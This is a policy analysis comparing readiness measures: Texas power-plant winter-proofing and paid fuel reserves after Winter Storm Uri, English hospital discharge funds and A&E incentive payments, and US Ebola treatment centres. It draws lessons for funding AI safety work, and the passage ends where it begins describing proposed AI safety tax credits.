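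## Texas: fuel payments alongside compulsory winter-proofing

After Winter Storm Uri, Texas introduced a permanent winter-proofing standard and a seasonal fuel payment for the same power grid, within about a year of each other. On 15 February 2021, so many power stations failed during the storm that the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, cut off customers to prevent a complete collapse. The blackouts peaked at about 20,000 MW of demand and continued until 18 February. According to The Texas Tribune's *Texas’ power grid weathered another winter storm* (2026), more than 4.5 million people lost power, and the storm led to 246 deaths and between $80 billion and $130 billion in economic damage.

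FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) reports that an average of 34,000 MW of generation was unavailable for more than two days. That was nearly half of the highest winter demand ERCOT had ever recorded. (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes reliability standards for the continent's grids.)

Cold equipment caused more of the failures than fuel shortages did, but how much more depends on the measure. At the worst hour, 51,173 MW of generating capacity was unavailable in Texas. T&D World's *ERCOT Files Preliminary Report with Texas Regulators on February Extreme Weather Event* reports that ERCOT attributed 54% of this to the weather and 12% to fuel shortages. Excluding the 15% that was already unavailable before the storm, weather accounts for 63% and fuel for 14%.

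FERC's *Final Report February 2021 Freeze Underscores Winterization Recommendations* attributes 44.2% of breakdowns to freezing and 31.4% to fuel, a much smaller gap than in ERCOT's figures. It includes neighbouring states and counts individual breakdowns over the whole event, whereas ERCOT's figures measure the capacity missing at one moment. By either measure, a policy that dealt only with fuel would have left most of the problem in place.

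Officials had plenty of warning. FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021) lists three earlier cold spells in ten years that endangered American grids, including one in 2011 that knocked out 29,700 MW. FERC and NERC made recommendations after the 2011 freeze (Utility Dive, 2021), but Texas did not require plants to follow them, so winter-proofing was in effect voluntary for the next decade. Until Uri, plants only had to attest that they were prepared, according to the Public Utility Commission of Texas, which regulates the state's electricity companies.

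### Inspections at every kind of plant

Later in 2021, the commission made winter-proofing compulsory. It ordered plants to carry out the decade-old recommendations, repair whatever had failed the previous winter, and confirm this in a notarised statement. ERCOT started inspecting them that winter. In 2022 the commission also required plants to prepare for summer heat, and those with repeated or major weather failures to get an independent engineering review. Senate Bill 3, the state law behind the rule, allows fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. A plant can get an exception if it documents its efforts, explains why it could not comply and submits a plan to comply later.

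Kezell (2026), in *2026 Summer Weatherization Workshop*, counts 4,588 inspections over five winters and three summers, including visits to the transmission sites that carry power from the plants. An inspector who finds a fault can give the owner a "cure period", a set time to fix it.

| Winter | Plant inspections | Plant cure periods | Transmission inspections | Transmission cure periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
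| 2021–22 | 302 | Not given | 22 | Not given |
| 2022–23 | 634 | 20 | 140 | 55 |
| 2023–24 | 341 | 11 | 129 | 1 |
| 2024–25 | 309 | 4 | 151 | 1 |
| 2025–26 | 344 | 0 | 165 | 0 |

Kezell, who runs the inspections for ERCOT, takes the decline in cure periods as a sign of high compliance. Most of the decline happened in a single year at transmission sites, where cure periods fell from 55 to one. Plants needed cure periods in about 3% of inspections in both 2022–23 and 2023–24, and the rate dropped only after that. Even if no site needed a cure period, that could partly be because owners had learned what inspectors look for. Kezell's figures also leave out fines and owners' spending on the work, so nobody can use them to calculate the rule's cost per failure prevented.

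### Paying for 48 hours of fuel

Winter-proofing a gas plant does not help if its gas fails to arrive. ERCOT therefore created the Firm Fuel Supply Service, which since the winter of 2022–23 has paid selected plants to keep backup fuel from 15 November to 15 March. Each plant must reserve enough fuel to run at its promised output for 48 hours and have enough emissions permits for three runs of that length. ERCOT also pays to replace the fuel a plant uses, which New England's last scheme did not do.

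ERCOT's *Firm Fuel Supply Service Request for Proposals* (2026) requires each plant to demonstrate its capability every year, either in a real emergency or in a one-hour test. A plant cannot sell more capacity than it delivered on average during that hour. ERCOT staff can also visit to check the tanks, meters and maintenance records. The test is a reasonable check that a plant can switch to oil, but owners must complete it by mid-August, so a plant can pass in hot weather. One hour of operation is also weak evidence that a plant would still be running on the second night of a freeze. The winter-proofing inspections cover some of what the test misses.

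Owners compete in an auction before each winter, and all winning bidders receive the same price. *Firm Fuel Supply Settlement Update* (Ögelman, 2023) and ERCOT's *Firm Fuel Supply Service Procurement Summary* (2024 and 2025) provide figures for three winters.

| Winter | Units paid | Capacity | Price per MW for the winter | Cost before clawbacks and refills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 19 | 2,940.5 MW | $18,000 | $52.8 million |
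| 2024–25 | 33 | 4,194.8 MW | $12,240 | $51.3 million |
| 2025–26 | 32 | 4,250.4 MW | $12,240 | $52.1 million |

ERCOT now gets about 45% more capacity for slightly less money than in the first winter. But competition can't have lowered the price much in the last two auctions, because ERCOT bought every unit that owners offered. The highest offer set the price for everyone and was exactly $12,240 both times, which suggests owners were bidding up to a price limit. The lowest offer in 2024 was $3,008, so that owner received about four times what it asked for.

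ERCOT's summaries give no baseline, so the size of the windfall is unknown. In 2025–26, 31 of the 32 units used oil as their reserve, and some had probably kept oil before the service existed. A reserve set aside for ERCOT may still be worth paying for, because an owner free to burn the oil could use it up on a day of high prices before an emergency.

Texas pays $12,240 per MW for 48 hours of reserved fuel, or $255 for each MWh the fuel can produce. New England's forward rate was $79 per MWh in its second winter, but each additional MWh in its first winter cost at least $309. Texas would pay less than $309 per additional MWh only if more than about four-fifths of its reserved fuel was additional. The comparison is a little unfair to Texas, because its payment also buys a duty to stay available and run when ERCOT asks.

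### Paid plants that were unavailable

In the first winter, eight of the 19 paid units failed to meet their obligations. Ögelman, an ERCOT vice president, told the board that seven had not been available throughout ERCOT's winter weather watches, and one had failed to start or keep running for a reason unrelated to fuel. ERCOT took back $25.7 million, almost half of the fees. Customers ultimately paid $31.3 million for the service, including $4.8 million for refilling tanks.

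This clawback was much harsher than New England's, where a plant with an empty tank lost a tenth of its payment for each trigger day. In Texas, a plant that was unavailable during a watch lost 90 of the season's 121 days of fees. For a 100 MW unit in the first winter, that was about $1.3 million of its $1.8 million in fees. The clawback protected customers' money, but ERCOT still had less backup capacity during the watches than it had paid for.

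If a plant failed after ERCOT called on it, the penalty was much lower when the cause was something other than fuel, at 15 days of fees, or about $220,000 for the same unit. An owner who doubted that a plant would start therefore had a reason to report it as available. Admitting the problem cost $1.3 million, while hiding it cost $220,000 if the plant failed when called and nothing if ERCOT never called. ERCOT can remove a plant from the service, which limits this incentive but probably doesn't eliminate it.

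ERCOT has revised the service after every winter, according to its *TAC Report* (2025). In 2024, market participants discussed making clawbacks proportional (Grid Monitor, *Meeting Summary*, 2024), and ERCOT lists a revision from that discussion among the current rules. Proportional clawbacks are fairer to a plant that drops out for a few hours, but they give its owner less reason to spend money on preventing a short failure, which could come at the worst moment of a storm.

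Failures have continued on a smaller scale. In the winter of 2025–26, ERCOT removed some units from the service and later readmitted them, which reduced the total it had bought by 4.2 MW.

### Fewer plant failures in later storms

ERCOT has not ordered a systemwide blackout since Uri. Kezell compares the storms using a severity score and the largest share of dispatchable capacity that was out at one time. Dispatchable plants can run on demand, as gas and coal plants do, so the outage figures exclude wind and solar.

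| Storm | Severity score | Largest share of dispatchable capacity out |
|---|---|---|
| Uri, February 2021 | 2,886.5 | 33.1% |
| Landon, February 2022 | 323.5 | 12.6% |
| Elliott, December 2022 | 763 | 18.6% |
| Heather, January 2024 | 1,200 | 10.5% |
| Enzo, January 2025 | 475 | 9.9% |
| Kingston, February 2025 | 466.5 | 7.7% |
| Fern, January 2026 | 722 | 7.1% |

Milder weather explains much of the improvement since Uri, because no later storm has reached half of Uri's severity score, but it doesn't explain the improvement since Elliott in 2022. Fern was almost as severe as Elliott, yet the share of capacity out was 62% lower. Heather was considerably more severe than Elliott and also caused fewer failures. The winter-proofing rule was already in force during Elliott, so these comparisons show changes between its early and later years. They are consistent with the rule working gradually,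 as inspectors reach more plants and owners repair what broke in the previous storm.

The rule probably does not explain all of the improvement. At Elliott's worst point, almost 20,000 MW was out, including wind and solar, and about 12,000 MW had been out before the storm. Owners attributed only about 4,500 MW to cold weather or fuel, according to ERCOT (2023). Preventing all of those failures would have reduced outages by far less than 62%. The rule could have had a larger effect if some owners recorded frozen parts as ordinary equipment faults, or if preparing for inspections led them to fix other problems. Still, much of the improvement probably came from better maintenance, newer plants or having fewer units under repair when the storm arrived.

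ERCOT had inspected 255 plants before Elliott, and only four of them (1.6%) had weather-related outages during the storm. This is encouraging, but hard to interpret without the outage rate among plants that ERCOT had not inspected.

The fuel payment also helped during Elliott. Some gas plants faced their usual cold-weather restrictions, and ERCOT used paid reserves to replace the lost capacity. Although eight of the paid units fell short that winter, ERCOT's operating reserves never dropped below 4,052 MW during the storm, well above the 2,300 MW at which it declares an emergency.

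### What else kept the power on in January 2026

The effects of either policy during Fern are hard to separate from everything else that had changed. ERCOT had forecast a peak of 84,500 MW if customers did nothing to reduce their use. The actual peak was 75,922 MW (Woodfin, 2026, *System Operations Update*), below the winter record of 80,525 MW reported for February 2025 (ERCOT, 2025). Oil and gas producers had cut their use by about 4,200 MW and cryptocurrency miners by about 4,100 MW. Schools and businesses had closed, and cloud cover kept parts of the state slightly warmer than expected.

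Batteries briefly supplied more than 7,000 MW. Texas had almost none in 2021. Aaron Zubaty, who runs the battery company Eolian, told The Texas Tribune that high summer prices in 2022 and 2023 had persuaded developers to build them. Neither the winter-proofing rule nor the fuel payment caused this growth. Solar power had also grown quickly but supplied only 3,167 MW at the peak. Ice disabled about 13,500 MW of wind capacity, although much of it would not have produced power anyway because winds were low.

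ERCOT also runs the grid more cautiously than it did before Uri. The *2024 State of the Market Report* (2025) by Potomac Economics, the independent market monitor, found that ERCOT's average reserve purchases had risen substantially in five years and exceeded those of other American grid operators. ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) says the operator can now also bring plants online earlier and has a new market design that makes better use of batteries.

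ERCOT was separately paying Braunig Unit 3, a plant near San Antonio, to remain open under a special contract, much as New England had done with Mystic. Braunig's owner finished repairing the unit shortly before Fern. When a large unit in central Texas failed during the storm, power lines between San Antonio and Houston came close to overloading, and ERCOT relied partly on Braunig.

The Firm Fuel Supply Service, by comparison, supplied 340 MW, which was 8% of the capacity ERCOT had paid for and less than 0.5% of peak demand. Batteries supplied about 20 times as much. Without the paid fuel, ERCOT would almost certainly still have met demand, though with a smaller margin in an area where gas was restricted. Conditions became tight only after the storm, on 28 January, when operators had to order extra plants online and use offline reserves, according to ERCOT's *System Operations Update* (2026).

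### When rarely used fuel is worth buying

A fuel reserve can be good value even if nobody uses it, because it provides protection in an emergency. Matthew Boms, who heads a Texas clean-energy trade group, points out that most batteries last for a few hours rather than days. Running for three hours, 7,000 MW of batteries would supply 21 GWh. The fuel reserved for 2025–26 could supply 204 GWh, almost ten times as much.

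At the worst hour of Uri, fuel shortages had shut down 6,124 MW of power plants. Today's paid reserve could replace about 70% of that capacity, but the blackouts lasted about four days, and the reserve would run out after two unless trucks could refill the tanks.

A rough calculation indicates how rare such a disaster could be before the payments cost more than they saved. The paid capacity equals about a fifth of the demand that ERCOT cut off in 2021. Suppose it would have prevented a fifth of the damage for half of the emergency. At the lower damage estimate of $80 billion, that would have saved $8 billion, enough to cover about 150 years of payments at $52 million a year. If only a quarter of the fuel is additional, the saving covers nearly 40 years. These figures could be far off, because damage isn't proportional to the megawatts lost. But they suggest that Texas can tolerate a large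 windfall if the payment makes even a modest difference in a storm like Uri.

That argument assumes another storm would cause a similar shortage, which the winter-proofing rule is meant to prevent. Across the whole grid, then, each policy makes the other less necessary. At a single plant, however, each measure makes the other more valuable. Suppose a gas plant has a 20% chance of freezing up in a severe storm and an independent 20% chance of losing its gas supply, so it has a 64% chance of running. Winter-proofing that lowers the freezing risk to 5% raises this to 76%, and stored oil that removes the fuel risk raises it to 80%. Doing both raises it to 95%. This gain of 31 percentage points is more than the separate gains of 12 and 16 combined, because stored oil helps only if the plant hasn't frozen.

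### Basic protection by rule, extra fuel by payment

A rule works well for basic winter protection because almost every plant needs it and nobody knows in advance which ones will freeze. An inspector can check whether the pipes are insulated and the heaters work. Paying every plant for this protection would give a windfall to owners who had already installed it. Under the rule, owners pay at first, though customers probably cover some of the cost through higher electricity prices.

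Backup fuel is a better candidate for payment. Some plants already have tanks and can switch to oil, while others would need expensive new equipment. Wind and solar farms have no use for it at all. An auction lets ERCOT buy a limited amount from the owners who can provide it most cheaply, as long as there are more offers than it needs. In 2024 and 2025 there weren't. (A similar division could apply to AI, with basic duties for every developer and payments for a few costly extras.)

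Neither policy does much about the gas supply. A different agency, the Railroad Commission of Texas, regulates gas producers and pipelines and oversees their winter-proofing. In August 2025 the State Auditor's Office found that the commission was not adequately checking whether gas facilities were winter-proofed. The commission disputed this and said it had done more than 7,400 inspections in the 2025 fiscal year. Texas does not require the commission to publish which facilities are winter-proofed or how they perform in extreme cold, so outsiders can't compare the gas system's record with the power plants' record.

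This gap matters more under the 2026–27 terms, because plants can receive the fuel payment with only a contract for gas stored elsewhere. ERCOT set a budget of $54 million and aimed to spend at least 70% of it on plants that store fuel on site or control their own off-site storage. It capped offers at $17,083 per MW for on-site fuel and $2,183 per MW for contracted gas. At those caps, 70% of the budget would buy about 2,200 MW of capacity with on-site fuel, and the rest could in principle buy about 7,400 MW with contracted gas.

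Storing fuel off-site provides much more capacity for the same money, but a full tank next to a plant is available even if a pipeline freezes. ERCOT requires the storage site and pipelines serving a contracted plant to be state-designated critical facilities. The reliability of the off-site reserve will depend heavily on how well the Railroad Commission enforces its winter-proofing rules.

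## Hospital readiness funding in England and the United States

A hospital that needs more nurses has to find, hire and train them, much like an AI company that needs a team to watch for misuse. This is harder to do quickly than filling a power station's oil tank, which a station with enough money can do within weeks. England has repeatedly paid for extra care in winter, often at short notice. The United States paid for a network of Ebola treatment centres after 2014, and several of them have since closed for lack of funds.

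### England's discharge fund of 2022–23

English hospitals come under pressure every winter, partly because many patients who are well enough to leave have to wait for help at home or a place in a care home. While they wait, they occupy beds that emergency patients need. *Hospital discharge funds* (Baylis, Bottery and colleagues, 2023) reports that hospitals had about 13,440 such patients on an average day in December 2022, around 30% more than a year earlier.

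The government set up a £500 million fund to discharge these patients sooner. It gave £200 million to local councils, which arrange social care, and £300 million to integrated care boards, the regional bodies that plan health services. The minister's letter to those bodies, *Adult Social Care Discharge Fund* (2022), and the government's *Rapid evaluation of the 2022 to 2023 discharge funds* (2023) give the main dates.

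| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2022 | The government announces the fund |
| 18 November | Local bodies learn how much each will get |
| December | They receive the first 40% |
| 9 January 2023 | The government announces a second fund, of £250 million |
| 11 January | The number of delayed patients peaks |
| By the end of January | Local bodies receive the remaining 60% |
| 31 March | Original deadline for spending the money |

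Most of the money therefore probably arrived after the worst of the winter. More than four months passed between the announcement and the end of January. A delay that long would use up well over half of the adaptation buffer for AI hacking abilities.

The government already knew that short notice was a problem. The Health Foundation's *Short-term social care funding for hospital discharge* describes an official survey about staffing money that councils received in 2021. Of 59 councils, 58 would have liked more time to work with care providers beforehand, and 55 thought the spending period was too short. The government announced the 2022 fund considerably earlier in the season, but took eight weeks to tell recipients their shares.

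Baylis and colleagues interviewed 29 people in six areas, all of which had started planning for winter in the spring or summer. Most had to write a second plan when the fund appeared. One area took the risk of spending in September, before it knew its share, while another didn't start spending until well into December.

### Why a few months' money buys overtime

Local bodies spent £486 million of the £500 million. The largest share, £107 million, went on staff, followed by £97 million on care at home and £95 million on beds for short-term care. Nearly half of the staffing money went on bonuses and similar payments to keep existing workers. Areas spent 91% of their planned budget for overtime, but only 79% of that for local recruitment.

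The timing of the funding explains much of this difference. If a council receives its money in mid-December, takes six weeks to hire a care worker and three more to train them, the worker starts in mid-February, six weeks before the money runs out. An existing worker can do an extra shift the day after the money arrives. Few people will leave a permanent job for such a short contract, and a council that doesn't know whether it will have more money in April can't easily offer a longer one. One council added its own money to turn three-month posts into twelve-month ones.

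Overtime pay has limits too. Some local bodies reported that tired staff preferred time off to extra pay. Higher basic pay may work better, at least for keeping staff. Two of the six areas paid care providers to bring forward the minimum wage rise due in April 2023, and the head of a care association said some workers had written to tell the council they had dropped plans to look for another job.

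Agencies can supply staff quickly, but they charge more when everyone needs staff at once. A council official told Baylis and colleagues that agencies "could really name their price" because every area had money to spend at the same time. The Institute for Government (2023) noted reports that care providers had charged twice their normal fees that January. At double the price, £1 million buys half as much care, and £500,000 of it is a windfall for the provider.

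Interviewees also said that neither hospitals nor social care had a reserve of trained staff. Areas that hired for the winter often took people from other services nearby, which added little or nothing to the total number of staff. Project Glasswing had a similar shortage of people who could repair software.

Not all of the money paid for new work. Some local bodies told the government that they had used it for their ordinary work. The fund's rules allowed spending on discharging patients but not on preventing admissions, which all six areas considered more important. Some therefore used the fund for discharge schemes they had already planned, then spent the money this freed on preventing admissions. That may well have been better for patients, but a payer who checks only the invoices would credit the fund with the discharge schemes rather than the prevention work it actually added.

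The government required local bodies to report every fortnight on the beds and hours of care they had bought, and every day for the second fund. They didn't routinely collect much of the information it wanted, so they estimated some of the figures. Officials in the six areas complained that the reports measured purchases rather than whether patients left hospital sooner.

### Whether more patients left hospital

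The government's evaluation found some sign that the money helped. In June 2023 there were about 3,000 fewer delayed patients than there would have been if the 2020 to 2022 trend had continued. In the winter of the fund, the number of delayed patients grew by 6% between 1 December and the peak, compared with 24% in winter 2021–22.

Both results have other possible explanations. The steady rise in delayed patients ended after October 2022, before the first payment arrived, although a few areas had already begun to spend. The number then fell by about 930 between the January peak and the end of March, and by a further 1,250 in the three months after the funded period. Some schemes may have kept helping into the summer, but hospitals are usually under less pressure then. The smaller rise in the second winter could also be partly because hospitals already had nearly as many delayed patients as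 they could hold, with 13,545 on 1 December compared with 10,377 a year earlier.

Comparing areas would have given more convincing evidence, but this was very difficult because every area received money at the same time and those with the worst delays received more. Higher spending seemed to go with fewer delayed patients when the evaluators looked at the £500 million alone, although the result reversed when they added the second fund. Discharges of patients who needed further care rose by 17% between October and the first three months of 2023, but they had already been rising before the fund and rose no faster afterwards. The fund probably helped somewhat, though the evidence is too weak to estimate how much. The government would have learned much more if it had paid a few randomly chosen areas a month earlier.

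The second fund shows more clearly what happens when money arrives very late. Of its £250 million, £200 million was for "step-down" beds, where patients could stay for up to four weeks after leaving hospital, and for their care there. Areas had about two months to use the £200 million and spent only £138 million. The North West spent 97% of its allocation, and the North East and Yorkshire spent 24%. Almost 10,500 people moved into the beds, at an average cost of about £13,000 each. Some areas had already told the government they were struggling to find beds to buy when the fund required them to look for more.

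### A reward for shorter emergency waits

The following winter, NHS England, which oversees the country's health service, tried paying for results. The service's standard is that 95% of emergency patients should be admitted, transferred or discharged within four hours. It last met that standard nationally in July 2015, and the government set a temporary target of 76% for March 2024.

NHS England announced the first version of the reward in July 2023. Trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, could earn a share of £150 million for buildings and equipment. Under NHS England's *Urgent and emergency care winter incentive*, a trust had to reach 80% on the four-hour measure from January to March and take over at least 90% of ambulance patients within 30 minutes of arrival from October to March. Several trusts were on course to qualify, but most were consistently below 76% on the four-hour measure.

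NHS England then added three more ways for trusts to earn funding, listed in its *Urgent and emergency care capital incentive scheme*. The ten trusts with the best four-hour results in March would receive £2 million each. The ten that improved most since January would also receive £2 million each, and the next ten would receive £1 million each. These payments would total £50 million, with a maximum of £4 million for any one trust. HSJ, a news service for health managers, reported the offer in the week after the Budget of 6 March, when the month being assessed had already begun.

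Because January was already over when it was used as the baseline, no trust could let its results slip to make its improvement look bigger. But a trust that had been unlucky in January was likely to improve anyway. Trusts would also receive the reward in the next financial year and had to spend it on buildings or equipment, so they had to find other money for any extra shifts in March.

In March 2024, 74.2% of patients left A&E within four hours, up from 70.9% in February but short of the 76% target. Patient Safety Learning's *A&E target missed despite tough line from NHSE* reports that 38 of 119 trusts reached 76%, compared with 15 the month before. The improvement held in April, when the figure was 74.4%, according to NHS England's *Operational performance update*.

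Waits usually get shorter as winter ends, so the improvement since February overstates the effect of the reward. A comparison with the previous year is somewhat fairer. March 2024 was 2.7 percentage points better than March 2023 (NHS England, *Delivery plan for recovering urgent and emergency care*, 2024). *Capital Incentive Schemes*, a Royal College of Emergency Medicine (RCEM) analysis (Boothman, Pinedo and Boyle, 2025), puts the improvement over the whole year at only about one point. The 1.7-point difference is a very rough estimate of the effect of NHS England's final push, which also included asking hospital directors to sign personal commitments.

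With about 2.2 million emergency visits a month, 1.7 percentage points is about 38,000 patients. If the £50 million produced the whole improvement, it cost around £1,300 per patient. The true figure was probably higher because the letters and phone calls must have contributed, though trusts still have whatever they bought with the money.

### Patients the target did not count

Under the four-hour measure, a hospital gets full credit for getting a patient with a sprained wrist out after three hours and 50 minutes instead of four hours and ten, but none for shortening a wait from 14 hours to nine. Nuffield Trust's *A&E waiting times* puts the median visit in March 2024 at two hours and 37 minutes for patients who went home, and five hours and seven minutes for those who needed a bed. A hospital short of doctors can therefore raise its score most easily by moving them to less ill patients.

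In February 2024, some managers told HSJ that NHS England's regional teams were pressing them to concentrate on patients who would not need a bed, according to a summary by Patient Safety Learning (2024). One chief executive called the target "politically motivated" and chose to work on the longest waits and ambulance delays instead. The pressure existed weeks before the new prizes, which then rewarded hospitals for giving in to it. The government later told Parliament that it had not assessed the risk to the sickest patients (Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*).

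In the Society for Acute Medicine's *Failure to meet new A&E target "tragically inevitable and predictable"* (2024), the acute physician Tim Cooksley claimed after the March results that the sickest patients had waited longer. The national figures don't support this if he meant that their waits got longer that month. NHS England's *Emergency Care Data Set (ECDS) Data* (2024) shows that the share of patients in major departments who waited more than 12 hours from arrival fell from 11.4% in February to 10.3% in March, although a few large trusts were missing from the data. The median wait for patients who needed a bed fell by more than an hour between January and March.

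Cooksley could still be right in a weaker sense, because the end of winter should have shortened these waits anyway, and they might have fallen further if hospitals had given the sickest patients the same attention. Nobody has published a comparison that could settle this, such as one between trusts that followed the reported instruction and those that refused.

Sarah-Jane Marsh, NHS England's national director for urgent care, defended the organisation, telling HSJ that the service had agreed to the four-hour target in return for extra government money. She accepted that 12-hour waits were the most important clinically, but said four-hour waits mattered in their own right and that her teams watched both. The written instructions were also broader than the ones managers described. NHS England's *76% four hour standard*, a letter from Marsh and a regional director, asked hospitals to assess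 patients sooner, take them over from ambulances faster and alert senior staff about anyone close to the maximum waiting time. Managers may still have paid more attention to regional teams' phone calls than to the letter.

Marsh also disclosed that NHS England had paid out only 60% of the scheme's money.

### How quickly the gains faded

For 2024–25, NHS England offered another £150 million and, for the first time, rewarded trusts for reducing 12-hour waits. Most prizes depended on full-year results, but some still went to the trusts that performed best or improved most in March alone.

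The share of patients leaving within four hours rose from 73.4% in February 2025 to 75% in March, about half of the previous year's rise. The share waiting over 12 hours in major departments fell from 11.3% to 9.7%. Both measures then got worse in April. Over the full year, 12-hour waits became slightly more common despite the new prizes. Boothman and colleagues doubt that the scheme had any real effect nationally, noting that four-hour results had also improved by 1.9 points between December and January, when there was no special deadline.

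The effect is harder to dismiss at a few trusts. One rose from 67.1% in February to 88.4% in March, then fell more steeply than any other winner. Three trusts that entered the top ten in March dropped out in April. Similarly, New England's power stations had replaced less of the oil they burned once few cold days remained for which they could be paid.

The improvement was real while it lasted. Clinicians at one improved department described adding a porter, keeping an operations manager on duty until ten at night, and pressing the wards every day to send patients home. Patients who needed a bed began reaching the wards within four hours for the first time in months, so the sickest benefited too. None of this was expensive. Boothman and colleagues argue that it depended on constant attention from senior managers, which departments lost when the deadline passed. (RCEM would rather see the money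 go on hospital capacity, which gives it some reason to be critical.)

Other trusts won without changing much. At least six of those with the best four-hour results had been at or near the top for two years, and some were specialist hospitals for women or children, which treat fewer kinds of patient. NHS England also counted visits to nearby minor injury units towards a trust's score, to make trusts easier to compare and to encourage them to send simple cases elsewhere. Counting these visits lifted one trust from 93rd to eighth over the year.

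By March 2026, NHS England had tightened the terms. A trust now needed 90% of patients to leave within four hours and fewer than 5% to wait 12 hours, or a large improvement on the first measure along with fewer long waits. RCEM's *Minor, incentive-driven improvements in A&E performance 'no cause for celebration'* (2026) reports that the reward was £80 million and that 77.1% of patients left within four hours, the best result since summer 2021. Long waits fell slightly, though more than 135,000 people still waited at least 12 hours. Patient Safety Learning reports that NHS England's plan for those final weeks again singled out children, patients who didn't need a bed, and "near miss" cases just over the limit. The extra condition protects against neglecting very ill patients, but focusing on these other groups is still the easiest way to reach the national target.

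### Ebola treatment centres in the United States

Eleven people with Ebola were treated in the United States during the West African epidemic of 2014–16, and two died. Two of the eleven had caught the virus there from a patient who had arrived with it (*Use of Ebola Vaccine*). The federal government responded by designating 56 hospitals as Ebola treatment centres. It worked first with hospitals near the airports that received most travellers from the affected countries (*Systems for Rapidly Detecting and Treating Persons with Ebola Virus Disease*). Other hospitals were to identify and isolate suspected patients, then transfer them to a centre if necessary.

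Most of this preparation came too late for the patients who prompted it. They went to a handful of hospitals, at least one of which had been ready for years. Emory University Hospital in Atlanta built an isolation unit in 2002 with financial support from the neighbouring Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC wanted somewhere to treat its own scientists if they caught a dangerous disease in the laboratory or abroad, according to *Ebola Virus Disease*, an account by the hospital's staff. In 2014, Emory used the unit for the first Ebola patients treated outside Africa.

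An isolation unit is expensive mainly because of the people it needs. *Initial Costs of Ebola Treatment Centers in the United States* (Herstein, Biddinger et al., 2016) describes large teams of nurses, doctors, laboratory technologists, cleaners and waste specialists, who may have to look after a single patient for weeks. By 2019, US Ebola treatment centres had spent an average of $1.76 million each on setting up and staying ready, according to *Update on Ebola Treatment Center Costs and Sustainability, United States, 2019* (Herstein, Le et al., 2020). At that average, all 56 centres would have spent about $99 million in total. Spread evenly over five years, each centre's spending would have been about $350,000 a year, though they probably spent much more at the start.

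The centres relied heavily on federal money that could have expired in 2020, and Herstein and colleagues were unsure whether the centres could keep going without it, or for how long. Many of the same researchers had surveyed the units in 2016 and found that hospitals were struggling to work out how to sustain what they had just built (Herstein, Biddinger and colleagues, 2017).

Preparedness seemed to improve at ordinary hospitals too. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Improved Preparedness for Emerging Infectious Diseases After the Ebola Outbreak* (2018) found that 71% of administrators thought their hospital was unprepared for Ebola patients in 2014, compared with 14% for 2017. Hospitals had updated their emergency plans, trained staff, bought supplies and held drills.

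This is weaker evidence for readiness payments than it looks. The inspector general asked for both ratings in early 2017, so administrators were judging 2014 from memory, after a frightening epidemic and a good deal of work. Nobody tested whether a hospital could isolate a patient. Only ten of the 368 hospitals surveyed were special treatment centres, according to ContagionLive's *Ebola Readiness*, so most of the improvement happened at hospitals outside the programme. Fear of receiving the next Ebola patient may have been enough to make hospitals prepare. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals may be unable to sustain preparedness for infectious disease outbreaks* reports that most administrators also worried about maintaining their preparedness.

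### Covid-19 and the closures that followed

The next major epidemic was Covid-19. Ten of the Ebola centres were also regional centres with specialised biocontainment units, and many of these units were among the first in hospitals to take Covid-19 patients, according to Flinn, Hynes and colleagues (2020), in *The role of dedicated biocontainment patient care units in preparing for COVID-19*. The unit at Johns Hopkins in Baltimore also helped plan the wider hospital system's response, train its staff and carry out research.

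This account comes from people who worked at Johns Hopkins, and they did not compare it with similar hospitals that had no such unit. It is still plausible, because protective clothing, isolation and safe waste disposal are useful against many infections. The units are less likely to have made much difference to the number of beds, because a team that can look after one or two Ebola patients can't care for hundreds of people with Covid-19. The main value of such a team in a pandemic was probably in teaching everyone else.

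Some centres did not last. *Institutional readiness to provide critical care to patients with viral hemorrhagic fever*, published in 2025, reports that several had recently shut down their special capabilities because of inadequate funding. That year there were outbreaks of Marburg virus in Tanzania and of a type of Ebola in Uganda. (The United States had 11 federally designated centres in December 2020, but that count seems to cover only the regional ones, so it does not mean that 45 had closed.)

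Closing some of them may have been sensible. The country treated no confirmed Ebola patient between the end of the West African epidemic and December 2020, and a smaller network might cope well with a few cases. Losses are harder to see at centres that stay open, because the room and its equipment look the same even as trained staff leave. If a fifth of a unit's trained staff leave each year and nobody replaces them, about half of the team remains after three years and a third after five.

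### What outlasted the funding

The Emory unit had a customer next door that might need it at any time, even without an epidemic. Other capabilities also tended to last when they were useful outside the emergency. In England, most of the areas that Baylis and colleagues studied kept some of the staff they had hired or the new ways of working they had tried. Some used money from other budgets, and some used the salaries of posts they had been unable to fill. One hospital turned its discharge lounge into a short-stay ward staffed around the clock and kept it open after the fund ended.

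Extra beds and hours of care were harder to keep. Officials spoke of a "cliff edge" in March 2023. Some had started services they felt they couldn't withdraw from patients, so they had to find the money themselves. The fund worked best as a trial that gave councils evidence to argue for permanent spending. An AI company could treat a paid period the same way if the team it hires for one release could then test the next model.

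The government has since given more notice, committing £600 million for hospital discharges in 2023–24 and £1 billion in 2024–25, so local bodies could plan the second year before the first had ended. This should make it easier to offer workers proper contracts, though it also makes the payment much less temporary. Baylis and colleagues call the winter funds of recent years "recurring non-recurrent funding", because the government paid them regularly while treating each one as an exception. Local bodies came to need the money every winter but could not use it to promise anyone a job.

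## Proposed tax credits and prizes for AI safety work

Under the best-known American plan to reward AI safety, a company would claim the money on its tax return the following year. The money would arrive even later than England's funding for winter hospital discharges, much of which came after the number of delayed patients had peaked. Other plans would pay the customers of AI companies or offer prizes for safer models. No government seems to have tried any of these plans, so the evidence comes from calculations based on their terms, four decades of tax credits for ordinary research, and some mathematical models.

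### A 25% credit with more than one formula

A tax credit reduces a company's tax bill dollar for dollar. In March 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) began urging Republicans in Congress to put a 25% credit for AI safety spending into that year's main budget bill, as Axios reported. Under ARI's *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a company could claim the credit only if it spent more on qualifying research than in the previous year. It would also have to publish its findings, with redactions where security required them, and maintain a published policy on managing the risks of its models. The credit would expire after ten years.

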